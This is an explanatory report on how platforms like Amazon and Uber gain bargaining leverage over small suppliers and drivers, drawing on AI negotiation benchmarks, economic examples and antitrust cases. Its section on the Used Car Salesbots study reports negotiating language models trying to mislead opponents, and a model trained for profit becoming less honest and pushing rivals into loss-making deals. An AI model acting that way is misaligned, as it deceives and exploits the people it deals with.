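| Study | Most capable models tested | Difference it found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | o3, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 | Weak sellers earned 7% to 14% less |
| Shah and colleagues | o4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini | Small models mostly ignored leverage |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Haiku earned about 13% less as a seller |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Flash | Leading models close together, small open ones far behind |
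| Liang and Xu | GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | Flagships made no loss-making deals with their own copies but split the surplus very differently |
| de Avila-Armenta and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B | Language models lost to the two best programs |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since, so these results don't cover the latest ones. Outright errors have fairly clearly declined across generations. Loss-making contracts were common with models from 2024 and almost absent with those from late 2025, and there is no reason to expect them to return.

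Differences in how much each model gets for its owner have lasted longer. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models, which they ranked partly by a public rating based on users' votes. More capable agents increased the total gain and also took more from weaker opponents. Play turned from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current frontier models. Letting agents reason longer did not reliably help.

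Other tests had similar results. *TERMS Bench* evaluated 13 agents and found that frontier models almost always reached a deal but differed in how much of the surplus they got. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that frontier models keep distinct bargaining styles and are still easily swayed by the first number mentioned. Even the close scores that Liu and colleagues found among the three leading models leave room for a difference in price. Their formula awards 45 of the 100 points for agreeing quickly at any acceptable price, so the 3-point gap between the best and worst of the three as sellers equals about 5% of the bargaining range.

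Small suppliers are most likely to be affected by the gap between a maker's large and small models, because the small ones are cheaper and software companies have an incentive to build them into low-cost products. In the supply-chain experiment, that gap reduced a supplier's share of the surplus by 14 percentage points, even though GPT-5-mini almost never signed a contract that lost money.

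## What the platform knows about its suppliers

A platform that knows the worst price a workshop would accept can have its agent offer exactly that price and refuse to change it, even if the agent's language model is no better than the workshop's. A platform that has handled a workshop's sales for years may be able to work out this price, or come close. The evidence on what happens next comes from ride-hailing, a laboratory simulation and a pilot with one Amazon vendor. None of it covers a marketplace that sets a separate fee for each seller.

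### From sales records to a reservation price

| What the platform sees | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Sales and restocking | Whether the supplier still earns money on current terms |
| Returns | How much of each sale goes on refunds |
| Price cuts | How low a price the supplier can bear |
| Advertising bids | How much profit the supplier expects from a click |
| Answers to past offers | Which terms were good enough and which were not |

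Suppose the maker of the lamp that sells for 100 pays a 15% commission and 11.5 for fulfilment. During a two-month sale it cuts its price to 90, which leaves 65 after those fees. It pays 0.30 per click for advertising and one click in ten leads to a sale, so advertising costs it 3 per lamp. Returns cost another 1, which leaves 61. The maker keeps sending in new stock throughout the sale, so a lamp probably costs it no more than 61 to make. It later turns down a promotion at 85, which would have left it about 57, so its cost is probably between 57 and 61.

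The reservation price also includes what the maker could earn elsewhere. The platform can't see that directly, but the maker's answers to offers reflect it. If the platform also buys lamps wholesale, and the maker accepts 75, refuses 65 and then accepts 71, the maker's reservation price is between 65 and 71.

The platform can also compare suppliers. If it knows how thousands of small manufacturers responded to past offers, it can predict how a similar firm will respond to a first offer.

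All these signs can mislead. Sellers sometimes clear old stock at a loss or cut prices temporarily to climb the search rankings, and an owner may refuse a good offer out of annoyance. There is no public evidence that Amazon uses its records to estimate the worst terms each seller would accept, although its use of sellers' data to compete with them led to an EU antitrust case.

### One price or four

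Suppose a platform wants one unit from each of four suppliers, whose reservation prices are 60, 65, 70 and 80. Each unit is worth 100 to the platform.

| Price offered | Suppliers who sell | Platform's gain | Suppliers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to everyone | 1 | 40 | 0 |
| 65 to everyone | 2 | 70 | 5 |
| 70 to everyone | 3 | 90 | 15 |
| 80 to everyone | 4 | 80 | 45 |
| Each supplier's own reservation price | 4 | 125 | 0 |

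The platform's best single price is 70. If it knows all four reservation prices and makes individual offers, the fourth supplier sells as well and the total gain rises from 105 to 125. The platform gets all 125, which is 35 more than it gets with the single price. Of that 35, 20 comes from the new sale and 15 from the suppliers who would have sold anyway.

The second outcome is more economically efficient, but it leaves every supplier with a bargaining weight of 0. The fourth supplier now has a customer but is no better off.

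Suppliers would keep some of the gains if the platform's estimates were imprecise. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low. To avoid refusals, the platform has to offer 5 more than it estimates, so each supplier gains either 10 or nothing. On average the platform gains 105 and the suppliers 20, so both sides do better than with a single price of 70, though the cheapest supplier does worse. If the error is below 3.75, the suppliers as a group do worse than with the single price. Suppliers may therefore do better when the platform knows their limits roughly than when it doesn't know them at all, and much better than when it knows them precisely.

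Suppliers can also protect themselves by refusing offers above their limit. If the supplier with a limit of 60 accepts 70 for its first order and the platform then offers 60 for the second, the supplier gains 10 in total. If it refuses 70, and the platform concludes that its limit is 80 and offers 80 next time, the supplier gains nothing on the first order and 20 on the second. This only works for a supplier that can do without the first order. It also fails if the platform sends less work to suppliers who refuse, as some Uber drivers suspect Uber does.

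### How Uber changed drivers' pay

Uber shows drivers a price for each trip, and they can accept or refuse it but not propose another. Drivers are like other small suppliers in this respect, although the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that British Uber drivers are workers, with rights such as the minimum wage.

Uber used to pay its British drivers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, first 20% and later 25%. In 2020, it began to set the price of each trip in advance, which it calls upfront pricing, according to *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* by Worker Info Exchange International, which is suing the company. Dynamic pricing later broke the link between what the passenger pays and what the driver gets. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) dates the start of dynamic pricing in London to February 2023. Both amounts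 now depend on the place, the time, the chance that the driver or passenger will cancel, and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose.

Binns and his colleagues at the University of Oxford obtained Uber's own records of the trips. Data protection law lets people request the data a company holds on them, and 258 British drivers did so through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

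After adjusting for inflation, the drivers' average hourly pay, not counting costs such as fuel and insurance, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. These figures count all the time a driver is logged in and available. Uber prefers to count only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one, and by that measure pay fell from £37.01 to £35.91.

The difference between the two measures implies that drivers were busy for about 60% of their logged-in time before the change and 53% after it. Roughly four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay therefore came from longer waits between trips, and a fifth from lower pay while working. A platform can make drivers wait longer by adding more of them, without knowing anything about any individual driver, and several people who helped design the study blamed a recruitment drive.

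### A stable average that hides a larger cut

Uber says the share it keeps has been stable for years. In the study, its average share of a fare is still 25%, but the median rose to 29%. The University of Oxford's press release, *Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025), reports only the increase. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

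Uber's average cut can stay the same while its income rises, because it takes a larger share of expensive trips. With a fixed cut of 25%, it would earn £12.50 in total from a £10 trip and a £40 trip. If it takes 10% of the first and 40% of the second, the average cut is still 25%, but it earns £17.

Binns and colleagues found that the amount Uber kept per hour of a driver's trip time, before its other costs, rose 38%, from £8.47 between 2020 and early 2022 to £11.70 in 2023 and 2024. They don't mention adjusting these figures for inflation. British consumer prices rose by about a fifth between the middles of the two periods, so the real increase may be closer to 15%.

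Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole year before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before.

### Does Uber estimate what each driver would accept?

In February 2024, Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was targeting different trips to different drivers based on their preferences and behaviour. He said the focus was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". An estimate of how likely a driver is to cancel is close to an estimate of the driver's reservation price, the lowest pay the driver will accept. So Uber can make individual offers, and it has described something like them as its goal.

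The study doesn't show how far individual pay has gone. A direct test would compare what Uber offered two drivers for the same trip at the same moment, but the study used each driver's own records, which don't allow this comparison.

Another result suggests that individual differences in pay are fairly small, at least as a share of all the variation. The test used a statistical model that predicts the pay for a trip from more than 60 of its features, such as distance, duration and time of day. A model trained on trips from 2022 failed completely on trips from 2023, so drivers could no longer rely on what they had learned about which jobs paid well. But a model trained on trips from 2023 explained 89% of the variation in pay in 2024. If Uber were mainly paying according to who was driving, the features of the trip would not have explained so much.

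That still leaves room for individually set pay. Much of the variation in pay arises because long trips pay far more than short ones. If Uber offered one driver £10 and another £9 for the same trip, the model would explain almost as much of the variation as before, but the second driver would earn 10% less.

The drivers who did better after the change also accepted slightly more of the trips they were offered. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that Uber lowers its offers to drivers who say yes. Uber may reward acceptance. One driver wondered whether the system was ignoring him because he had just rejected two trips. Or drivers who get better offers may have less reason to refuse them.

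### Uber's reply and the court case

Uber rejected the study. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), a spokesperson said that the company did not recognise the figures, that British drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before, and that drivers get a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber received. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer. The breakdown is an improvement, but it gives a weekly average rather than the split on each trip, where Uber's larger cuts appear.

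Some of Uber's other arguments are stronger. Upfront fares, which it introduced in many US cities, let drivers see the fare and destination before accepting a trip, as The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reported. Drivers had asked for this information, which makes it easier to refuse a bad trip. Uber said it would pay less for long trips and more for short ones, so some drivers should have gained.

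The sample is also a weakness, because the 258 drivers are a small part of the roughly 100,000 in Britain and had all signed up with a campaigning organisation, so they may have been unhappier with Uber than most. Binns and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay from the effects of changes in demand, traffic and the number of drivers. In the United States, *FairFare* (2025) found that Uber kept an average of 30% of the fare on 76,625 rides by 45 drivers, but it pooled rides from 2017 to 2024, so its average can't show whether the new system raised Uber's share.

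A court may get better data from a collective action that Worker Info Exchange International brought in Amsterdam in September 2026 for drivers in seven European countries. Richardson (2026) reports in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* that the group accuses Uber of making automated decisions about pay and work that breach EU data protection law. The consultancy Oxera, which the group hired, estimated that affected drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year in Britain since 2021 and €7,500 a year in the Netherlands since 2022. The British estimate starts two years before the change that Binns and his colleagues studied, so Oxera's figures and theirs don't measure the same thing.

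### The better-informed agent that got less

A simulation in *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) produced the opposite of bargaining theory's prediction that an agent who knows the other side's limit will take most of the surplus. Five language models bargained with copies of themselves over cheap groceries such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and the seller made offers at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint if the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's. Sometimes one side knew both reservation prices while the other knew only the range in which its opponent's might fall.

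| Model | Share kept by a seller who knew more | Share kept by a buyer who knew more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% |

When both sides knew everything, they split the surplus roughly equally. Miceli-Barone and his co-authors think the informed agents conceded towards the extreme opening offers of the uninformed ones. The informed agents tried to mislead, but their claims weren't believable enough to move the price. GPT-5.2, which also judged all the conversations, rated their honesty at 1.0 to 1.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4.

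A seller can gain from knowing less than the buyer. For the rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. Suppose each limit is at the middle of its range, so the seller would accept $1.65 and the buyer would pay $2.55. A buyer who knows the seller's limit has no reason to offer less than $1.65, while a seller who knows only the buyer's range might open at the top of it, $3.00. If they then concede at the same pace, they meet at about $2.33, and the seller gets 75% of the surplus. If both sides know the other's limit, or neither does, the same calculation gives $2.10 and an equal split.

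A platform's agent would probably not repeat this mistake for long. The informed agents went wrong by haggling, and a platform that knows a supplier's limit doesn't need to haggle. It can make one offer slightly above the limit and refuse to change it, much as Uber shows a driver a price. A retailer that does want to haggle can set its opening offer with a formula, which won't drift towards the supplier's asking price.

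Training also removes the mistake. When the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible as an informed buyer, the average price moved in its favour by about 45% of the gap between the two limits. One version trained as a seller pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's limit, so its untrained opponents lost money, though its deal rate was 28 percentage points lower. Training made the model less honest in both roles. Each training run used at most 192 hours on one graphics processor, or the equivalent, which is very little for a platform.

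The result still suggests that a general-purpose model may negotiate worse when a company gives it a file on each supplier. The company would have to test the model with and without the file to find out.

### Planning with vendors without asking for their costs

Amazon Science's *How mechanism design theory helps optimize Amazon-vendor collaboration* describes Flo Pro, a system Amazon has tested for cooperating with a wholesale vendor that doesn't disclose its costs. Amazon normally decides how many units it wants at each warehouse and when, without knowing whether the vendor could ship to a different warehouse much more cheaply. The vendor doesn't know what it costs Amazon to move goods on to customers.

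In Flo Pro, Amazon and the vendor each have a software agent that has access only to that side's costs. A coordinating program proposes a delivery plan and a set of prices, and each agent replies with the plan it would prefer at those prices. The program adjusts its proposal until the two agents agree. The vendor then pays Amazon for any extra costs the new plan causes Amazon.

*Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li, 2026) presents the theory and a small example in which a vendor delivers 100 units to a retailer's two warehouses.

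| | Retailer's preferred plan | Joint plan |
|---|---|---|
| Units to warehouses 1 and 2 | 40 and 60 | 10 and 90 |
| Retailer's transport cost | $220 | $250 |
| Vendor's transport cost | $610 | $460 |
| Total | $830 | $710 |

The vendor saves $150 and pays the retailer $30, so it keeps the entire gain of $120 and has no reason to lie. Its payment depends only on the retailer's costs, so it does best under the plan with the largest saving after those costs, and the coordinating program finds that plan only if the vendor's agent answers truthfully.

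A retailer may not want to give away all of the gain, so the paper adds an "activity fee". With a $50 fee, the vendor pays $80 in total and keeps $70. If the fee were above $120, the vendor would refuse and both sides would go back to the old plan. The retailer doesn't know that limit, so the paper suggests trying different fees on different groups of suppliers over time.

The retailer can again search for the vendor's reservation price by charging for each unit that the joint plan moves, raising the charge and watching what the vendor does. In the example, each of the 30 moved units is worth $4 to the vendor after the vendor has covered the retailer's extra cost. If the vendor still agrees at a charge of $3 a unit, the retailer knows that the vendor's gain is at least $90. If it refuses at $5, the gain is below $150. The paper calls the first figure a "lower bound on the gains to the supplier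 that we could appropriate". The retailer can therefore estimate how much the vendor would pay, even though the vendor has never disclosed a cost.

Amazon tried Flo Pro for nine weeks with one large consumer-goods manufacturer and reports real savings, but not how much or who kept them. Payments go only from the vendor to Amazon. Amazon also both runs the system and takes part in it, which the paper acknowledges could make vendors doubt it. A vendor can't check whether Amazon has stated its costs correctly, and overstating them is one of the methods the paper gives for collecting the fee.

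Amazon Science lists as possible next uses negotiations with vendors and planning with sellers who use Amazon's warehouses. A small supplier has reason to ask whether its answers this quarter will affect what it pays next quarter. The proof that honest answers are in the vendor's interest assumes that the charge is fixed. At $3 a unit, the vendor in the example gains $30 by agreeing. If refusing would persuade the retailer to cut the charge to $1, the vendor would gain $90 in every later quarter, so it would do better to refuse, even though the plan would have left both of them better off.

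## Marketplace rules that weaken a supplier's alternatives

A platform can profit from estimating a supplier's reservation price, and also from lowering it through rules that make selling elsewhere less worthwhile. Competition authorities have fought such rules for more than a decade, mostly those of Amazon and Booking.com. Their cases concern marketplace sellers and hotels on posted terms, and occasionally wholesale vendors. None involves a negotiation agent, but any agent that bargains for a supplier starts from what the supplier could earn elsewhere.

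### How selling elsewhere becomes unprofitable

Suppose the lamp sells for 100 on the platform, which takes a fee of 27.5, and the maker keeps 12.5 after its other costs. A rival store charges a fee of 10. The maker could sell the lamp there for 85 and keep 15, and the shopper would save 15 too. But the rival store has fewer visitors, so if the maker left the platform, it would sell two lamps there for every three it sells now. That averages 10 for each lamp it sells now, which is the outside option in the earlier example.

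A parity clause forbids the maker from charging 85 in the rival store while charging more on the platform. If it charged 100 in both places, it would keep 30 on each lamp sold in the rival store, but shoppers would have little reason to go there. If it charged 85 in both, it would lose 2.5 on every lamp sold through the platform.

The clause weakens a maker's alternative to the platform because all the makers accept it at once. The rival store can't attract shoppers by cutting its fees, because no seller may turn the lower fee into a lower price. The store stays small, so a maker that leaves the platform finds few customers there, even though the clause no longer applies to it.

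Amazon dropped its parity clause in Europe in 2013 and in the United States in 2019. But it still compares its sellers' prices with those in other shops, and a seller whose price is too high can lose the Buy Box, now called the Featured Offer. According to the Japan Fair Trade Commission's *アマゾンジャパン合同会社から申請があった確約計画の認定について* (2026), each product on Amazon's Japanese site has a single page, even if several firms sell it, and that page shows only the Featured Offer. Most shoppers never open the separate page that lists the other offers.

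Say the maker sells 200 lamps a month on Amazon, earning 2,500, and 20 in the rival store at 85 each, earning 300. Amazon may respond to the lower price by taking away the Buy Box. If that would cut the maker's Amazon sales by more than 24 lamps a month, the maker earns more by giving up its sales in the rival store.

Delivery can have a similar effect. If the maker pays an independent warehouse 600 a month plus 3 per lamp, shipping all 220 lamps that way costs about 5.70 each. If Amazon favours sellers who use its own warehouses and the maker moves 200 lamps there, shipping the other 20 through the independent warehouse costs 33 each, far more than the 15 the maker earns on each lamp. Amazon will also ship orders from other shops for a separate charge, but then it sets part of the maker's cost of selling elsewhere.

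### What the maker loses

In the wholesale version of the example, the maker earns 12.5 when its outside option is 10, the platform's is 25 and the bargaining weight is 0.5. If the maker's outside option falls to 0, it earns 0.5 × (40 − 25), or 7.5. The price drops by 7%, from 72.5 to 67.5, but the maker's profit drops by 40%.

The two sides are now bargaining over 15 instead of 5, so a drop in the maker's bargaining weight from 0.5 to 0.3 costs it 3 instead of 1. A platform that has closed off the maker's alternatives therefore gains three times as much from a tougher agent.

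A marketplace seller on posted terms can lose just as much without bargaining. In the earlier fee example, low-cost workshops made lamps for 60 and high-cost ones for 78, and all could earn 10 elsewhere. With 30% of workshops low-cost, the platform's best fee was 12. If the workshops lose that alternative, the best fee rises to 22, and every workshop loses 10 to the platform.

Removing suppliers' alternatives can also help some of them while hurting others. Where half the workshops were low-cost, the platform's best fee was 30, and the high-cost workshops stayed away. Without an alternative, the high-cost workshops would pay up to 22, so the platform cuts its fee to 22 and signs up everyone. Each low-cost workshop gains 8, each high-cost one loses 10, and the platform earns an average of 22 per workshop instead of 15.

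### The view that an alternative is only a floor

Economists disagree about whether a worse alternative changes a negotiated price. In the model of offers and refusals described earlier, the maker keeps 15 whether its alternative is worth 10 or nothing, because it wouldn't leave for either. On this view, a supplier's alternative guarantees it a minimum but doesn't otherwise affect the price.

The table compares the two rules for makers with different bargaining skill. Under the floor rule, the maker gets its bargaining weight times the whole surplus of 40, but never less than its own alternative is worth, and never more than the 15 that remains after the platform gets the value of its own alternative.

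| Maker's weight | Weighted rule, option 10 | Weighted rule, option 0 | Floor rule, option 10 | Floor rule, option 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 4 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The rules give different results for a maker that bargains as well as the platform, but nearly the same result for one that bargains badly, which would lose most of its profit under either. The choice of rule therefore matters less for small suppliers, because a firm facing a take-it-or-leave-it offer is close to the bottom row of the table. If tougher agents weaken the bargaining positions of more suppliers, more of them will need the floor.

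Laboratory evidence is mixed. *An Outside Option Experiment* favoured the floor rule. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Munighan, 1993) varied outside options together with the cost of delay, the risk that talks would end and who moved first. Its results largely contradicted the theory. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. Still, players' behaviour tended to differ more between situations where the theory predicted a bigger difference.

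An alternative can hurt the person who has it. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* models a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer values the goods. A buyer who values them little can normally show it by answering slowly. If the seller might sell elsewhere, delay becomes risky and that signal weakens, so keen buyers no longer reliably accept the first offer and the seller earns less.

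A supplier's alternatives affect the deal if talks might collapse against both sides' wishes, as Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed, and also if the supplier has to live on them while talks continue. A vendor whose orders Amazon has stopped is in the second position, since its only income until the two settle comes from sales to others. The weighted rule probably fits that vendor better than it fits one still delivering under last year's contract.

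### Germany bans Amazon's price caps

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, has given the fullest public account of how Amazon polices prices. According to the authority, Amazon has more than 70% of the German market for marketplace services to commercial sellers. Amazon's software uses current and past prices on Amazon and in other shops to calculate a changing price cap for each offer. Linklaters' *Amazon’s price control scheme prohibited* describes three checks.

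| What the software finds | Amazon's label | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Price far above the cap | Pricing error | Amazon removes the offer |
| Price above the cap | Price too high | The offer loses the Buy Box |
| Price, with shipping, above the lowest price at an outside competitor | Price not competitive | The offer loses the Buy Box, and the seller sees a suggested price |

The last check can be harsher than a parity clause, which covers only the seller's own prices. If another shop sells the same lamp at a loss to clear its stock, the maker has to match that price or lose the Buy Box. The Bundeskartellamt (2025) added that Amazon can also move offers that fail the check down the search results and exclude them from advertising. If no seller meets the cap, the product may have no Buy Box at all.

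The authority sees harm to both sellers and other online shops. Sellers may be unable to cover their costs at the capped price, and small and medium-sized ones are the most likely to leave. Other online shops have little reason to cut their prices, because Amazon's sellers will soon match them and shoppers will have no reason to switch. The authority suggested that Amazon lower its fees instead. In the lamp example, with a cap of 85, the maker loses 2.5 on every sale when the fee is 27.5 but would earn 10 if the fee were 15.

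Amazon argues that the ruling misunderstands competitive retail and could hinder innovation (Matussek, 2026, *Amazon Told to Drop Price Policy, Pay $70 Million in Germany*). Wolters Kluwer's *A Bee in the Bundeskartellamt's Bonnet* also criticizes the ruling, noting that a fifth of products on the German marketplace already sell at a loss, often because sellers want to clear stock or launch new products, and that shoppers may now see worse prices in the Buy Box.

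The same article reports an average net margin of 12.5% on the other four-fifths, which somewhat supports the authority's worry about costs. If a seller with that margin has to cut a price from €100 to €90, its 15% commission falls by €1.50 and its profit drops from €12.50 to €4. Most sellers could survive such a cut on a few products, but hardly on all of them.

On February 5, 2026, the Bundeskartellamt prohibited all three checks. Amazon may control sellers' prices only in exceptional cases such as price gouging, and must then tell each affected seller which price triggered the control and what the limit was. The authority also ordered Amazon to hand over €59 million of its estimated gains. The money goes to the German state, and the amount may rise, according to JD Supra's *German Competition Authority Deploys Novel "Profit Skimming" Power For The First Time*. PPC Land's *Germany bans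 Amazon from controlling third party seller prices on marketplace* (2026) reports more than 200,000 sellers, so even if the money were divided equally among them, each would get less than €300.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice will hear the case on January 26, 2027, according to *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon* (Schebitz, 2026).

### A settlement in Japan

Japan's regulator examined a very similar rule, which Amazon introduced there in September 2019. A seller could qualify for the Featured Offer only if its price was no higher than the lowest price for the same product in a number of other online shops. The comparison counted shipping and subtracted loyalty points. If nobody qualified, the product page showed no offer, not even the cheapest one on Amazon. Amazon told sellers by email and on their sales dashboard that they had lost the place because of their price.

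The Japan Fair Trade Commission was concerned about rival shops as well as sellers. If a rival cuts its commission or pays for a sale event and prices there fall, Amazon's sellers have to match those prices on Amazon to stay visible, so the rival gains no customers from the discount it funded.

Amazon offered changes, and on November 11, 2026 the commission accepted them without finding that the company had broken the law. *Japan FTC Approves Amazon Plan to Ease Seller Pricing Rules* (2026) reports that within six months Amazon must clearly display its cheapest offer for a product even if other sites are cheaper. The commission will monitor Amazon for five years and can reopen the investigation if the company breaks its promises.

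This helps some sellers much more than others. If the lamp's maker is the only firm selling that lamp on Amazon, it always has the cheapest offer there, so it could charge 85 in the rival store and still appear on Amazon at 100. A shop that resells a well-known brand alongside ten other shops gets nothing from the change unless its offer is the cheapest.

Turkey's competition board, however, cleared Amazon in an investigation into automatic pricing mechanisms, according to Gide's *The Turkish Competition Board Clears Amazon Turkey* (June 2026).

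### The American lawsuits

In September 2023, the FTC and 17 states sued Amazon, alleging that it illegally maintains a monopoly. They accuse it of punishing sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere by taking away the Buy Box or burying their products in search results. They also say sellers practically have to use Amazon's delivery service to qualify for Prime, its fast-delivery subscription. They argue that sellers faced with high Amazon fees raise their prices everywhere to avoid the penalty, so even people who never shop on Amazon pay more.

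In the lamp example, a maker that needs 12.5 per lamp could charge 82.5 in the rival store, where the fee is 10. If it must charge the same price everywhere, it will charge 100 there too, so the rival's shoppers will pay 17.5 more.

Amazon answers that a shop has no duty to promote a bad deal, that its delivery service is optional, and that an FTC victory would mean higher prices and slower delivery. In August 2026, responding to the separate lawsuit over its advertising auctions, it wrote that it works to meet or beat other retailers' prices and that the average price of a click on its sponsored search ads stayed flat from 2019 to 2024 after adjusting for inflation (Amazon, 2026).

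The promise to match other retailers' prices is good for shoppers in the short run, but the FTC argues that rivals have less reason to cut prices if they know Amazon and its sellers will match them.

A judge in Seattle will decide the case without a jury. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) gives March 29, 2027 as the trial's start date, but Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the two sides are arguing about whether to postpone it. The lawsuit began more than three years ago, and Knox reports that sellers say Amazon's fees and policies have got worse since then.

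California's lawsuit covers wholesale vendors as well as marketplace sellers. A vendor that guarantees Amazon's margin may have a reason to push up prices in other shops. If Amazon cuts the lamp's price from 100 to 95 to match Walmart, the vendor owes Amazon the missing 5, and can avoid paying it by persuading Walmart to go back to 100. The state claims that Amazon used well-known brands such as Levi Strauss to raise prices at Walmart and Target. Amazon has said that the state's demands would force it to feature higher prices.

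In 2026 the state asked for an immediate order to stop the conduct, and the judge refused. Law360's *Amazon Beats Calif. AG's 'Ill-Conceived' Injunction Bid* reports that he criticised the request as last-minute and said the state had not shown that the conduct was continuing. The ruling doesn't decide whether Amazon broke the law. The trial was due to begin in January 2027, but the judge has since called that date unrealistic.

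Shoppers are also suing Amazon over its vendor pricing policies, which they say made them pay more on the marketplaces of Walmart and eBay. A federal judge has partly approved the suit as a class action, according to Law360's *Consumers Win Partial Class Cert. In Amazon Antitrust Suit*.

### Seller data and delivery in Europe and Britain

In 2020 the European Commission accused Amazon of using private data about marketplace sellers, such as their orders, revenue and page visits, to decide what Amazon itself should sell and at what price. This can weaken a supplier's position even if nobody estimates its reservation price, because a platform that copies a seller's best product needs the seller less. In the lamp example, if copying raises the platform's outside option from 25 to 30 and the maker can earn nothing elsewhere, the maker's profit falls from 7.5 to 5 under the weighted rule and from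 15 to 10 under the floor rule.

The Commission also investigated whether Amazon favoured its own products, and sellers who used its delivery service, when it awarded the Buy Box and admitted sellers to Prime. Amazon disagreed with several preliminary findings but made binding promises, and in December 2022 the Commission closed both cases without finding an infringement.

Amazon agreed not to use sellers' private data for its own retail business and to treat all sellers equally when choosing the Buy Box winner. It also agreed to show a second offer if it differs enough in price or delivery, and to let Prime sellers choose their own carriers. The commitments on Prime and the second offer last seven years. The others last five, so the commitment on data expires at the end of 2027.

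Britain's Competition and Markets Authority accepted similar promises from Amazon in November 2023, again without a finding against the company. Sellers there can negotiate their own delivery rates with independent carriers and keep the Prime label. For the lamp's maker, this could mean sending all 220 lamps through one warehouse again, at 5.70 each instead of 33 for the last 20.

In 2021 Italy's competition authority fined Amazon €1.13 billion for reserving Prime and other advantages for sellers that used Amazon's delivery service, though a court later reduced the fine.

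These promises improve a seller's position inside Amazon more than its alternatives outside. They don't stop Amazon from comparing sellers' prices with those in other shops, a practice Germany banned three years later. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a law for the largest platforms, does prohibit parity clauses and measures with the same effect. Wolters Kluwer finds it worrying that the Commission left this question to Germany, since sellers in the other 26 member states don't benefit from the German order.

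### Booking.com's parity clauses

Hotels have fought over parity clauses for longer than Amazon's sellers have. A wide clause forbids a hotel from offering a room for less anywhere else, including on rival platforms, while a narrow clause forbids this only on the hotel's own website. Booking.com used wide clauses until 2015, when it switched to narrow ones in Europe under pressure from the French, Italian and Swedish authorities. Several countries then also banned narrow clauses.

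Booking.com defended the clauses as protection against free riding. A guest could find a hotel on Booking.com, read the reviews, then book more cheaply on the hotel's own site, and the platform would earn nothing. The argument has some force. If a room costs €100 and the commission is 15%, the hotel can offer it directly for €92. The guest then saves €8, the hotel earns €7 more, and Booking.com loses its €15 commission.

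After Germany banned the clauses, Booking.com asked a court in Amsterdam to declare that they had been lawful, and German hotels responded with a claim for damages. The Amsterdam court referred the question to the EU Court of Justice, which held in September 2024 that neither kind of clause was objectively necessary for a booking platform to operate. Courts therefore have to examine the effects of parity clauses as they would those of any other restriction on competition, and may still find some of them lawful.

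By then Booking.com had already dropped the clauses across the European Economic Area to comply with the Digital Markets Act.

Spain's competition authority fined Booking.com €413 million in July 2024, half for imposing unfair terms on hotels and half for shutting out rival platforms. It found that Booking.com forbade hotels to undercut it on their own websites but reserved the right to cut the price of their rooms itself. Booking.com also ranked hotels partly by how many bookings they made through it, which gave them a reason to take more bookings through the site. The company said it would appeal, and argued that most of the authority's concerns should be dealt with under the Digital Markets Act.

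### What hotels did with their freedom

Because countries ended parity clauses at different times, researchers could compare hotels that were free to set lower prices with hotels that were not. *Evaluation of Best Price Clauses in Online Hotel Bookings* (Hunold et al., 2018) made this comparison using the prices of nearly 30,000 hotels. After Booking.com dropped the narrow clause, a hotel's own website was more often the cheapest place to book. Hotels also offered rooms on Booking.com more often, even though they could now undercut it, which is some evidence against the fear of free riding.

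Many hotels, however, did not start charging different prices on different platforms after Booking.com and its rival Expedia gave up their wide parity clauses. In a 2016 survey by ten European competition authorities, 79% of hotels had not done so, and nearly half didn't know about the change. A 2022 European Commission study found no significant difference in competition between countries that had banned parity clauses completely and countries that had not. The commissions that platforms charged had stayed roughly stable.

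Fear of losing visibility is a likely reason. In a second paper, from 2020, Hunold and two colleagues found that hotels appeared higher in a booking platform's search results when they charged more on other channels. That would be expected if platforms punish hotels for undercutting them, but the pattern alone doesn't prove they do so deliberately.

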